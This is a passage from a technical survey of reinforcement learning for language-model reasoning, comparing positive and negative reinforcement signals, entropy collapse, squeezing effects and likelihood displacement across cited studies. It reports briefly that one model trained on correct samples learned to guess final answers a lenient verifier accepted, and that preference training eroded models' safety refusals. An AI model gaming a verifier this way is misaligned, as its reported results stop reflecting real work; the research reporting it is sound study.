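AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so NSR's lead over the base model at pass@256, 53.3% against 46.7%, is 16 problems against 14. If the models disagreed on only two problems, and each model was equally likely to be the one that solved each, NSR would solve both by chance a quarter of the time. PSR trails the base model by one problem on the same test set.

With 256 samples and $k=256$, the pass@k estimator can't average over smaller subsets, so each problem counts as solved or unsolved, and one lucky response can change the result. The estimates at $k=64$ are steadier. On AIME 2025, NSR scored 40.2% at $k=64$, GRPO 37.3%, PSR 30.9% and the base model 30.8%. NSR's lead is clearer here than at $k=256$, though the scores still rest on 30 problems.

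AMC23 is another set of competition problems, with 40 problems in total. The base model and NSR solved all 40 at pass@256, GRPO and PPO each solved 39, and PSR solved 37. Since the base model already solved every problem, this test set could show a loss of coverage but not a gain.

MATH provides much stronger evidence because its test set has 5,000 problems. PSR's 5.7-point deficit is about 285 problems, far too many to attribute to a few lucky samples. NSR tied on MATH. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that, on this model, PSR reduced coverage and NSR preserved it, but only weak evidence that NSR expanded it.

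The sampling temperature may also exaggerate PSR's losses. Zhu and colleagues tested every version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B at a temperature of 0.6, which sharpens a distribution that PSR has already sharpened. Chen and colleagues found that Codex did better at higher temperatures when it had many tries. Testing each model at its best temperature for each $k$ would show how many of the missing solutions a different temperature could recover and how many PSR had made unreachable.

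### Three base models and less favourable results

Tang and colleagues also separated the two signals, using three base models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Qwen3-8B-Base and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a Qwen model fine-tuned on another model's long solutions. They trained for 300 steps on a different set of mathematics problems, DAPO-Math. They compared the results with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that lets token probabilities rise further before clipping stops the update, which helps keep unlikely tokens that appear in correct answers available.

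On all three models, training with one signal did worse than training with both. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, either signal alone raised the training reward, but less than DAPO did. With the distilled model, either signal alone hurt performance, and only the combination improved it steadily.

Under PSR, Qwen3-8B-Base's reward dropped sharply and later recovered, but the model had learned to guess the answer without working through the problem. Under NSR, its reward fluctuated without steady progress, and its output eventually became gibberish. Zhu and colleagues likewise report that performance declines when NSR continues for hundreds of updates.

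NSR's coverage also looked less impressive. In Tang and colleagues' best result for NSR, its pass@32 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B was comparable to DAPO's. They concluded that the earlier claims about negative reinforcement hold only for certain models.

The two sets of results conflict less than this conclusion suggests. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, NSR scored 94.1% on MATH at $k=32$ and PPO scored 93.4%. On AIME 2025, NSR led GRPO by 1.8 points, or about half a problem. DAPO is also harder to beat, because its clipping rule already protects some of the variety that GRPO loses. Tang and colleagues also split each batch into 16 parts and updated the model after each one, while Zhu and colleagues used four parts. More of Tang and colleagues' updates therefore relied on samples from an older version of the model.

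Studies disagree about whether single-signal training works as a general method. Zhu and colleagues often found NSR alone to be as good as GRPO, but Tang and colleagues found that it could make a model worse than it was before training. One of Tang and colleagues' models had already learned long reasoning from another model, and a result from Qwen2.5-Math-7B may not hold for such models.

Tang and colleagues confirmed on the distilled model that PSR reduced entropy rapidly while NSR maintained it, on both training and validation problems. NSR also did better than PSR on validation problems even though its training reward grew more slowly or declined faster, so high training reward under PSR was a poor guide to performance on new problems.

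They counted n-grams, which are short sequences of consecutive tokens, in the models' responses. Their sharpening measure is the share of n-grams in the current responses that have already appeared in correct responses. Their discovery measure is the share that have never appeared before. PSR had the most sharpening and the least discovery, NSR had the reverse, and DAPO was in between. In all three runs, sharpening rose and discovery fell as training went on.

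These measures show that the two signals change the text in different ways, but new text isn't necessarily a new solution. Rewording the same proof or producing gibberish would also raise the discovery score. The sharpening measure has a similar weakness, since common phrases can appear in both correct and incorrect answers. Pass@k better tests whether the new text helps the model solve problems.

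PSR also made responses progressively shorter, while NSR made them longer. Tang and colleagues attribute this to positive reinforcement favouring the most efficient route to an answer, while penalties discourage mistakes without rewarding brevity. Dividing the loss by response length would also tend to shorten responses under PSR and lengthen them under NSR. Longer responses leave more room to check and correct a mistake, so a difference in length could account for some of the difference in pass@k between two runs.

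### Positive-only training compared with GRPO

Training on correct answers alone can still produce good accuracy. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) found that rejection sampling fine-tuning came close to GRPO on mathematics benchmarks. An improved version of the method learned faster than GRPO at first, but its entropy fell quickly and GRPO later overtook it. This fits Zhu and colleagues' results, where PSR was only about two points behind GRPO at pass@1 on MATH. The two methods differed much more at large $k$, which average accuracy doesn't measure.

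Xiong and colleagues also examined why GRPO outperforms plain REINFORCE. The largest gain came from discarding prompts on which every sampled response was wrong, while dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards helped little. NSR keeps those prompts and penalizes every response to them. Penalties may therefore help on prompts where the model has produced both right and wrong answers, but hurt on prompts where it has produced only wrong ones.

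Learning from failed solutions predates the current RLVR methods. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning by Eight-Fold*, trained models on stored solutions to mathematics problems. Fine-tuning on a model's own correct solutions helped, but it could also reinforce bad steps in solutions that reached the right final answer. Adding incorrect solutions, with credit assigned to individual steps, improved performance as much as using eight times as many synthetic problems. Their method identified which steps in a failed solution were at fault, whereas NSR penalizes the whole response.

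### Why Qwen models complicate the evidence

Most of these experiments used Qwen models on mathematics. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) reported in *Spurious Rewards* that a Qwen model could improve at mathematics even with rewards that shouldn't teach it anything, such as random rewards or rewards for wrong answers. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mirage or Method?* with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table shows accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark.

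| Reward used in training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 40.8% | 32.5% |
| Correct answers | 71.0% | 38.6% |
| Random | 57.5% | 26.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 57.0% | 26.4% |
| Correct format only | 55.3% | 31.5% |

Rewarding Qwen for wrong answers produced more than half the gain of rewarding it for right ones, but the same reward made Llama worse. Random, incorrect and format-only rewards all brought Qwen to about the same level, which suggests that part of its improvement came from an effect they shared, such as making the model more consistently use a style of answer it could already produce.

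On a Qwen model, lowering the probability of wrong answers and raising it can both improve accuracy, which weakens the case that NSR's gain in accuracy comes from learning which answers are wrong. This doesn't explain the whole gain, because NSR brought Qwen2.5-7B to 68.7% in Wu and colleagues' experiments, well above the score with any of the spurious rewards. Nor does it easily explain why PSR loses coverage and NSR keeps it, since Zhu and colleagues compared the two on the same model with the same problems.

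Test problems in the training data may also explain Qwen's behaviour. When Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, it completed the rest word for word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for Llama. On AMC23 the figures were 34% and zero. A high pass@256 on these benchmarks may therefore partly reflect memorisation. AIME 2025 avoids this contamination because it took place after Qwen2.5-Math came out, but it is the smallest of Zhu and colleagues' test sets.

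Wu and colleagues doubt that such leakage is the main cause. They found no sign of it in Operation, a set of puzzles in which models apply newly defined mathematical operations. Random rewards still raised Qwen's accuracy there from 27.2% to 53.6% and Llama's from 60.4% to 69.2%. They argue that weak or misleading rewards work when a model is already good at a task, regardless of its family.

Training on one problem may also improve Qwen's performance on others more readily. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) found that the gradients of easy problems had a cosine similarity above 0.7 for a Qwen model (1 would mean the same direction), but mostly below 0.6 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The paper suggests that this partly explains why reinforcement learning works well on Qwen. When gradients align, an update on one problem helps with many others, even if the update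 was made for a poor reason.

### Llama and logic puzzles

Wu and colleagues also trained both models with DAPO on only the correct or only the incorrect responses, keeping the other settings the same. They used mathematics problems and logic puzzles from the SynLogic collection, which both models could almost never solve before training.

| | Before training | DAPO | PSR | NSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
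| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 40.8% | 71.0% | 70.3% | 68.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH500 | 32.5% | 38.6% | 35.7% | 36.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | 1.5% | 42.6% | 24.8% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SynLogic | 0.8% | 21.0% | 13.0% | 0.0% |

Models learned nothing from the puzzles with NSR, a good deal with PSR, and much more with DAPO. Wu and colleagues conclude that negative reinforcement works only when the model is already strong at the task. Their Llama results on mathematics don't fit this very well. Wu and colleagues classify Llama as weak at mathematics, yet NSR improved its score by 4.4 points, slightly more than PSR did.

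The model's success rate during training explains the results better. Llama solved about a third of the MATH500 problems before training, so penalizing its mistakes could shift probability to correct answers that were already fairly likely. On the puzzles, nearly everything the model might write instead of a wrong answer was also wrong. Early in training, Wu and colleagues often had batches where no prompt had both a correct and an incorrect response.

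Sampling noise leads to the same prediction. When a model succeeds 1% of the time, NSR penalizes almost every sample, and most of these penalties only move probability from one wrong answer to another. NSR is therefore much noisier than PSR on such prompts, while the reverse is true on easy ones.

NSR also kept entropy high on the puzzles, but the models that kept high entropy were the ones that failed to learn, so their answers were varied but wrong. Wu and colleagues measured accuracy after training on each signal alone, so their experiment shows where NSR fails to teach a task but not how well either signal preserves coverage on Llama.

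### Penalties in programming

*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence from programming. It studies verifiers that reliably detect failures but accept some wrong answers. A program that fails a public unit test is certainly wrong, but one that passes may still fail the hidden tests. Before training, about a fifth of Qwen3-4B's programs that passed the public tests in CodeContests were wrong, as were almost two thirds of those that passed in another collection, TACO.

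Their method, NOPO, penalizes responses that fail and never reinforces those that pass. It weakens the penalty on a response once the model is less likely than the base model to produce it. It also scales the penalties on each prompt by the share of responses that passed, so it makes no update when every response fails. The table compares NOPO on Qwen3-4B with GRPO and Weighted-REINFORCE, which combines full penalties with a small positive reward.

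| | CodeContests, pass@1 | CodeContests, pass@512 | LiveCodeBench, pass@1 | LiveCodeBench, pass@512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 25.0% | 51.1% | 26.0% | 42.3% |
| GRPO | 37.2% | 48.5% | 29.4% | 41.7% |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 22.4% | 63.6% | 26.2% | 48.6% |
| NOPO | 26.9% | 67.0% | 25.3% | 50.9% |

GRPO again improved first-try accuracy but solved fewer problems than the base model at large $k$, six fewer out of 239 on CodeContests and one fewer out of 175 on LiveCodeBench. NOPO barely changed first-try accuracy but greatly increased coverage. On CodeContests it solved 40 problems that the base model missed in 512 tries and failed on only two that the base model solved. This is much stronger evidence of expansion than the two extra AIME problems.

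However, the setting favours penalties. GRPO reinforced every program that passed the public tests, including wrong ones, and after training a larger share of its accepted programs were wrong. A complete verifier would have prevented those errors. The main experiments also trained and tested on the same problems, although the hidden tests were not used in training.

Xu and colleagues tested whether the gains carried over to other problems. In one comparison, they trained Qwen3-4B on TACO using plain NSR and measured pass@16 on three collections not used in training.

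| | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests | CodeForces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 34.4% | 41.2% | 22.9% |
| NSR | 37.7% | 49.0% | 29.3% |
| NOPO | 39.4% | 51.1% | 33.8% |

Plain NSR improved on the base model in all three, so the benefit of penalties isn't limited to mathematics or to problems seen in training. NOPO did even better, which fits Xiong and colleagues' finding that prompts with only wrong answers are best left out. Xu and colleagues didn't include a PSR run, so their results don't directly show how positive reinforcement alone would affect coverage in programming.

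Their sampling settings may account for some of the gain. During training they kept only the 20 most likely tokens at each step and applied top-p sampling at 0.8. Wang, Steeves and Liu's theorem implies that penalties without matching rewards tend to raise entropy under this kind of truncation. Unless the training code corrected for the truncation, the penalties could have increased variety partly because of it.

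The evaluation used the same truncated sampling, which made it hard for the base model to use its less likely tokens even with 512 tries. A model with a flatter distribution has more tokens within the cutoff, which gives it an advantage at large $k$. Repeating the evaluation without truncation would show how many of the 40 new problems the base model really could not solve.

Fewer studies compare the two signals on agent tasks, where a model takes a series of actions. *ResRL* adjusts penalties according to how closely the tokens in failed answers resemble those in correct ones. It was tested on programming, agent tasks and function calling as well as mathematics, but its main comparison with NSR is in mathematics, where the reported improvement at pass@128 is 7.0%.

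## When a penalty narrows the distribution

Penalties kept entropy high in most of these experiments, but penalizing an unlikely token lowers it. The table shows what happens in the four-token example when the model draws D, the least likely token. The step size is again 1.

| | Before | Penalize D | Reinforce D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
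| D | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Entropy | 1.14 | 0.99 | 1.32 |

Penalizing D concentrates the distribution, and reinforcing it spreads the distribution out. When D is penalized, it loses less than 0.04, but A gains 0.08. The rest of A's gain comes from B and C, which the model didn't sample and no verifier checked.

### The covariance rule

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, give a rule for how a small update changes entropy:

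$$\Delta\mathcal H\approx-\operatorname{Cov}_{v\sim\pi}\bigl(\log\pi_v,\ \Delta z_v\bigr)$$

The covariance weights each token by its probability. It is positive when the update raises the logits of likely tokens relative to those of unlikely ones, and entropy then falls. The rule treats the logits at each position as independent. For a single draw in the four-token example, it gives these changes in entropy per unit of step size:

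| Token drawn | Probability | If reinforced | If penalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | −0.14 | +0.14 |
| B | 0.30 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| C | 0.15 | +0.20 | −0.20 |
| D | 0.05 | +0.18 | −0.18 |

If every on-policy draw is wrong and penalized equally, the average update is zero for any distribution. In the example, half of all draws are A, and penalizing A raises entropy. The other half are B, C or D, and penalizing those lowers entropy by just as much on average. The usual explanation for why on-policy penalties spread the distribution, that a model mostly samples its likely tokens, is therefore not enough by itself.

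The net effect therefore depends on which tokens are wrong. If A is wrong and the others are right, penalties raise entropy by an average of 0.07 per draw. If A is the only right token, they lower it by an average of 0.07. On-policy penalties spread the distribution when the most likely token is wrong more often than its alternatives, and narrow it when that token is usually right.

Cui and colleagues checked the rule by training Qwen2.5-7B with on-policy GRPO and treating each whole response as a single action. The covariance closely tracked the fall in entropy and stayed positive throughout training. It was larger on easy prompts, where the model's likelier responses were more reliably correct.

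The rule predicts the same average change in entropy for PSR and NSR because their average updates are the same, so it can't by itself explain why entropy fell faster under PSR in Zhu and colleagues' experiments.

A small number of tokens have a very large effect. Cui and colleagues scored each token by multiplying its log-probability by its advantage, each measured relative to its batch average. At the first training step, the mean score was 0.003, but the top 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.65.

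Many of these extreme tokens are probably rare ones that training penalizes. A likely token's log-probability can't exceed zero, and with eight responses per prompt its advantage can't exceed about 2.65, so it could score 5.65 only if the batch's average log-probability were below about −2. That would require an unusually uncertain model. A token with a probability of 0.1% and an advantage of −1 can easily score around 6.

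Cui and colleagues then applied a KL penalty to only the highest-scoring tokens, to keep their probabilities close to the values at sampling time. Once entropy under ordinary GRPO had levelled off, entropy with the penalty stayed more than ten times as high. Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 38.6% to 40.6% for the 7-billion-parameter model, with the penalty on 0.2% of tokens, and from 45.8% to 52.2% for the 32-billion-parameter model, with the penalty on 0.02%.

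### Testing sign and probability together

Tang and colleagues tested four groups of tokens: the most likely 20% and the least likely 20% in correct responses, and the same two groups in incorrect responses. They multiplied each group's advantages by 5 or by 0.2. The table shows the effect of a stronger update on each group.

| | Likely tokens | Unlikely tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforced, in correct responses | Entropy falls faster | Entropy rises |
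| Penalized, in incorrect responses | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

All four results match the covariance rule, and the one for unlikely tokens in correct responses helps explain why DAPO's looser clipping preserves variety.

Tang and colleagues also sorted tokens by the entropy at their position and found that stronger penalties at low-entropy positions made entropy fall faster. Penalizing a confident model's top token does spread probability out, but only slightly. With probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%, penalizing the top token raises entropy by only about 0.005, while penalizing one of the others lowers it from 0.17 to 0.06. Penalties at such a position therefore narrow the distribution whenever the rare tokens are wrong more often than the top token. Yeo and colleagues found that concentrating penalties on low-entropy tokens improved accuracy, so a penalty can narrow the distribution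 and still be useful.

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, derive a formula for the effect of a single draw $y$ with advantage $A$:

$$\Delta\mathcal H\approx\eta A\Bigl[\sum_v p_v^2(\mathcal H+\log p_v)-p_y(\mathcal H+\log p_y)\Bigr]$$

They call the right-hand side, without the step size $\eta$, the update's entropy polarity. Here "polarity" means the direction in which entropy changes, whereas Tang and colleagues' "sample polarity" means how the response was judged. An update with positive entropy polarity can reinforce a rare token or penalize a likely one.

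Zhang and colleagues found that this quantity closely predicted measured entropy changes, and that a small fraction of updates produced much of the total effect. When they trained models using only the updates that raise entropy, the models preserved variety but learned less effectively. Using only the updates that lower entropy improved the reward quickly at first, but entropy collapsed and later exploration suffered.

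Their method, PAPO, keeps both kinds of update and gives more weight to the entropy-raising ones when entropy is falling fast. With Qwen2.5-14B, it scored 3.3 points higher than DAPO on AIME 2024 and 2.1 points higher on AIME 2025.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that entropy collapses easily because models sample likely tokens more often, and reinforcing those tokens narrows the distribution. Frequency alone can't explain the collapse, because their formula averages to zero over the model's own samples when every sample has the same advantage. Likely tokens must also be correct more often, as the positive covariance in Cui and colleagues' experiment indicates.

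### The squeezing effect

Penalizing D in the four-token example moves probability to A from B and C as well as from D. Ren and Sutherland (2024) call this the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. They prove that, for a simple softmax classifier, a penalty always raises the probability of the most likely option other than the penalized one. Other likely options also tend to gain probability, while unlikely ones tend to lose it. The effect is stronger when the distribution is already concentrated and when the penalized option is already unlikely.

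The softmax update shows why. For a small step, penalizing $y$ changes the log-probability of another token $v$ by

$$\Delta\log p_v\approx\eta\Bigl[p_v-\Bigl(\sum_u p_u^2-p_y\Bigr)\Bigr]$$

so $v$ gains only if its probability exceeds the amount in round brackets. In the four-token example, the sum of squares is 0.365. Penalizing D sets the threshold at 0.315, so A gains, while B, at 0.30, just misses it. Penalizing A makes the threshold negative, so every other token gains. The sum of squares is never larger than the highest probability, which is why the likeliest token always gains unless it is the one penalized.

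The effect is clearer when the distribution is confident. If four tokens have probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%, a single penalty of size 1 on a rare token raises the top token to 99.1% and cuts the other two rare tokens to 0.4% each. If one of those two began a different correct solution, the model would now sample that solution less than half as often.

On-policy training limits this effect because the model rarely draws its unlikely tokens. Off-policy training has no such limit. Ren and Sutherland studied direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred ($y^+$) and one rejected ($y^-$). Let $h(y)$ be the log-probability of response $y$ under the model being trained minus its log-probability under a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model before DPO. The loss is then

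$$\log\left(1+e^{-\beta\,[h(y^+)-h(y^-)]}\right)$$

where $\beta$ controls how strongly the method resists moving away from the reference model. Lowering the loss raises $y^+$ relative to $y^-$.

Off-policy DPO takes its pairs from a fixed dataset, often written by people or other models, so both responses may be unlikely under the model being trained. Ren and Sutherland tracked responses similar to the preferred or rejected ones and found that none became more likely during off-policy DPO. The missing probability went to the greedy response, the one produced by choosing the most likely token at every step. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) also connects this squeezing with models repeating the same phrases after preference training.

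DPO weakens its updates once it has separated a pair well. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, finds that this is often not enough when the rejected answer is an "easy negative". The loss on such a pair is already small, but the penalty on the rejected answer can still be large enough to destabilize training.

### Likelihood displacement

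A preferred answer can also lose probability because the model represents it much like the rejected one. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for any fall in the probability of preferred answers during preference training. DPO's loss allows this because it depends only on the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities, which can widen while both answers become less likely.

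Razin and colleagues produced the effect with one-token answers. They trained models to respond to a statement with agreement or disagreement, then applied DPO to a single prompt per run. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
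|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Other forms of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Another form of "No", but also "Yes" |

The first case is harmless because the replacements mean the same thing. In the other two, some of the probability went to answers with the opposite meaning.

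With one-token answers, the softmax alone can't make the preferred token lose probability. If the logits were independent, a DPO update would raise the preferred token's logit, lower the rejected token's by the same amount and leave the others unchanged, so the preferred token would always gain probability. The loss must therefore come from the parameters that the tokens share.

A language model computes the logit of token $z$ as the inner product of a vector for that token, $W_z$, and a vector representing the text so far. Razin and colleagues show that, apart from a term that is the same for all other tokens, the log-probability of $z$ changes in proportion to

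$$\langle W_z,\ W_{y^+}-W_{y^-}\rangle$$

The vectors for "No" and "Never" have much in common, and the subtraction removes most of it. The remainder can point in a direction unrelated to "No", and the vector for "Yes" may happen to point the same way.

For longer answers, the representations of the text at each position matter too. Razin and colleagues measure this with a similarity score called CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity). To compute it, they add up the model's internal vectors over all positions of each answer, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the preferred answer's sum. They took groups of 512 pairs with different CHES scores from a standard preference dataset and trained models on each group. The higher a group's CHES score, the more probability its preferred answers lost. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the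 other didn't predict the loss.

Displacement can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. Each preference pair consisted of two of the model's own responses, with refusals preferred. The models already refused most requests, so both responses were refusals in over 70% of the pairs. After training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused only 33.4% of the training requests, down from 74.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT refused 54.8%, down from 80.5%. Refusals fell by similar amounts on held-out requests. Since the models generated these pairs themselves, on-policy data doesn't prevent the problem.

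Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length, prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Adding a supervised term that imitates the preferred answers also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less. Most of the discarded pairs contained two refusals or two harmful answers, and training on either kind of pair alone reduced refusal rates.

GRPO has a similar problem when wrong answers share many tokens with right ones, as in Deng, Ren and colleagues' single-update tests. But it has a safeguard that DPO lacks, which is that for small steps, its average update on a prompt raises the total probability of correct answers, even if some of them become less likely.

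One way to reduce the damage is to find the tokens responsible. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* defines a score that can identify harmful tokens before the update, and ResRL's similarity-based penalties serve the same purpose.

### Rare harmful outputs

On-policy training rarely penalizes unlikely outputs, which limits squeezing but also leaves rare harmful outputs largely untouched. A training run that samples 100,000 responses has only about a 10% chance of producing a given one-in-a-million output, but a model that answers a billion queries would produce it about 1,000 times.

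Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, point out that this gets harder as training succeeds, because the model samples fewer and fewer of the outputs that still need correcting. Their method, RePULSe, trains a second language model to find them. The second model aims at the distribution

$$\sigma(y)\propto\pi_\theta(y)\,e^{-\kappa r(y)}$$

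where $r$ is the score from a reward model and $\kappa$ sets how strongly the distribution favours low scores. This is like the tilted distribution behind a KL penalty, but with the sign of the reward reversed and the current model in place of the base model. It favours outputs that are both bad and reasonably likely, and it changes as the main model improves.

In each training step, RePULSe gives the main model an ordinary REINFORCE update on its own samples. It also samples responses from the second model, reweights them to match the target more closely, and trains the main model to make them less likely. Zhao and colleagues train the second model with forward KL so that it covers many kinds of bad output instead of producing the same one repeatedly.

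The first test used the small model DistilGPT2 with one prompt and responses of at most two tokens, so that the total probability of offensive outputs could be calculated exactly. PPO and REINFORCE cut this probability quickly at first but then barely lowered it further. RePULSe kept reducing it and reached a much lower level, with nearly the same average reward.

Zhao and colleagues then trained chat models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters on 20,000 prompts, some designed to provoke harmful answers. They counted a response as bad if its reward fell below a low threshold. At low rates of bad output, RePULSe balanced that rate against average performance better than the other methods, including one that used the same extra penalty but took bad outputs from the main model's own samples. It also appeared to resist an automated attack better, though that test used only ten prompts.

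All methods drew the same number of samples, so RePULSe made half as many updates to the main model. This made little difference because the models had almost stopped improving. With weaker KL penalties, training converged more slowly, and REINFORCE with twice as many updates did much better than RePULSe. RePULSe may also work poorly on models that are already well trained, since its second model would have few bad outputs to learn from. Developers would also have to keep the second model secure because its purpose is to produce harmful text.

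RePULSe deliberately penalizes unlikely outputs, where squeezing is strongest. The performance measure for the two chat models included a penalty for moving away from the original model, so severe narrowing would have lowered their scores. But the scores don't show whether each model kept its range of good answers. Testing that would require counting the different acceptable responses it gives before and after training.

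## Why penalties alone can break a model

Penalties can leave a model writing gibberish, which is worse than narrowing its answers, because a narrowed model can still solve problems. The risk comes from the logarithm in the update. A probability can't exceed 1, so its logarithm can't exceed 0, which limits how far training can reinforce a fixed set of correct responses. But as a probability approaches 0, its logarithm falls towards minus infinity, so training can keep pushing down a fixed set of incorrect responses without ever reaching a minimum.

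### How fresh samples limit the push

The factor $1-p$ in the softmax update grows as a token's probability $p$ falls, so repeated penalties don't get weaker. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) explains that on-policy training avoids this problem because the model rarely draws a response that it has made unlikely. The average push is then proportional to $p(1-p)$, which shrinks toward zero as $p$ does. Stored responses stay in the training data however unlikely they become, so the penalties on them don't fade in this way.

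Suppose a model chooses between one wrong and one right option, each starting with a probability of 0.5. The table shows the probability of the wrong option over time under small penalties, where one unit of time is 100 steps of size 0.01.

| Time | Penalized only when the model draws it | Penalized at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.06 | $6\times10^{-9}$ |
| 100 | 0.005 | $10^{-86}$ |

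With fresh samples, the probability falls roughly in proportion to $1/t$. With a stored example, it falls exponentially.

This is harmless in the example because the right option gains whatever the wrong one loses. In a language model, lowering a response's probability from $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-86}$ makes no practical difference to that response, but the changes to the shared parameters can damage other responses.

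A penalty doesn't specify what to produce instead, so the lost probability can go to irrelevant tokens rather than to the most likely alternative. *ECHO* (2026) found this after preference training with SimPO, a method similar to DPO that doesn't use a reference model. Probability spread to low-ranked tokens, and the model wrote strings of unrelated words, which standard repetition metrics didn't detect. A reward model preferred the original model's responses to the trained model's on about nine in ten prompts.

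### Long runs of negative reinforcement

With exact on-policy gradients, NSR minimizes the error rate, which can't fall below zero. Even so, Zhu and colleagues saw performance decline noticeably after hundreds of gradient steps of NSR. They saw no such decline with Weighted-REINFORCE, which includes a small positive reward of 0.1. They conclude that NSR's tendency to stop updating once errors disappear may not be enough to keep training stable, and suggest using NSR as a warm-up before ordinary reinforcement learning.

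Tang and colleagues saw a more severe failure with Qwen3-8B-Base, whose output eventually became garbled under NSR. Its accuracy stayed below 10% on most of the AIME 2024 and 2025 problems. They attribute the garbling to penalties that repeatedly move probability from likely tokens to others. A single penalty moves most of that probability to plausible alternatives, so this explanation depends on the small amounts that reach implausible tokens building up over many updates. Their setup may have made the problem worse, since most updates used slightly outdated samples and they had removed the KL penalty and the entropy bonus.

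PSR failed differently on the same model, which learned to guess final answers without any reasoning. The verifier accepted lucky guesses, and PSR reinforced them. Accuracy on most of the AIME problems fell by more than 10 points. The lack of penalties for wrong guesses can't fully explain the shift to guessing, because with fresh samples PSR has the same average update as NSR, and that update favours reasoning whenever reasoning is more accurate than guessing. Sampling noise, older samples or a loss that favours short answers could have caused the shift.

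Even samples from the current model can be slightly off-policy. Training systems often generate responses with one program and compute gradients with another, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Tang and colleagues found that training on incorrect responses widened this gap, and that larger penalties widened it further. Penalties could therefore make samples more off-policy, which would weaken the limit that on-policy sampling places on penalties and let the gap grow further.

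*ASymPO* (2026) describes a related problem in asynchronous training, where the model keeps changing while other machines generate responses. GRPO's advantages sum to zero within a group, but the loss multiplies them by quantities that depend on each response's current probability. If the training code doesn't have the original sampling probabilities as a common reference, correct and incorrect responses can enter the loss at different scales. Their contributions then no longer cancel, and training becomes unstable.

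### Where the baseline must lie

Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when training on another model's samples is stable. Their method, AsymRE, applies the plain REINFORCE update to responses from a distribution $\mu$, usually an older version of the model. It maximizes

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\bigl[(r(y)-V)\log\pi(y)\bigr]$$

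where $V$ is the baseline. Unlike in on-policy training, the baseline here determines where training ends up. With rewards of 1 and 0, $V=0$ again gives PSR and $V=1$ gives NSR.

The proof treats each response as having its own logit. Write $R_\mu$ for the average reward of the old samples. The average update is then

$$\Delta z_y=\eta\bigl[\mu(y)(r(y)-V)-(R_\mu-V)\,\pi(y)\bigr]$$

If $V$ is below $R_\mu$, the second term pushes down likely responses, and training settles on a stable mixture. If $V$ equals $R_\mu$, the second term vanishes. Each logit then moves at a constant rate forever, and the response with the largest value of $\mu(y)(r(y)-V)$ ends up with all the probability, unless there is a tie. If $V$ is above $R_\mu$, the second term pushes up likely responses, so any lead grows and the outcome depends on where the model started.

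Suppose the old samples come from the four-token distribution of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and B and C are correct. The average reward of the samples is then 0.45. The table shows the model's distribution after training if it starts from the same distribution.

| Baseline | A (wrong) | B (right) | C (right) | D (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| 0 (correct responses only) | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
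| 0.2 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 (incorrect responses only) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A baseline of 0 gives the filtered version of the old distribution, as in rejection sampling fine-tuning. Higher baselines favour B more, and C vanishes at a baseline of about 0.35, which is below the average reward.

Penalties alone can also lock in a wrong answer. If the model starts with a probability of 97% on A and 1% each on B, C and D, and trains only on the incorrect old samples, it ends up always choosing A. The frequent penalties on A hardly lower its probability because it is already so high, while each penalty on D raises it. PSR and NSR therefore differ off-policy, even with exact gradients.

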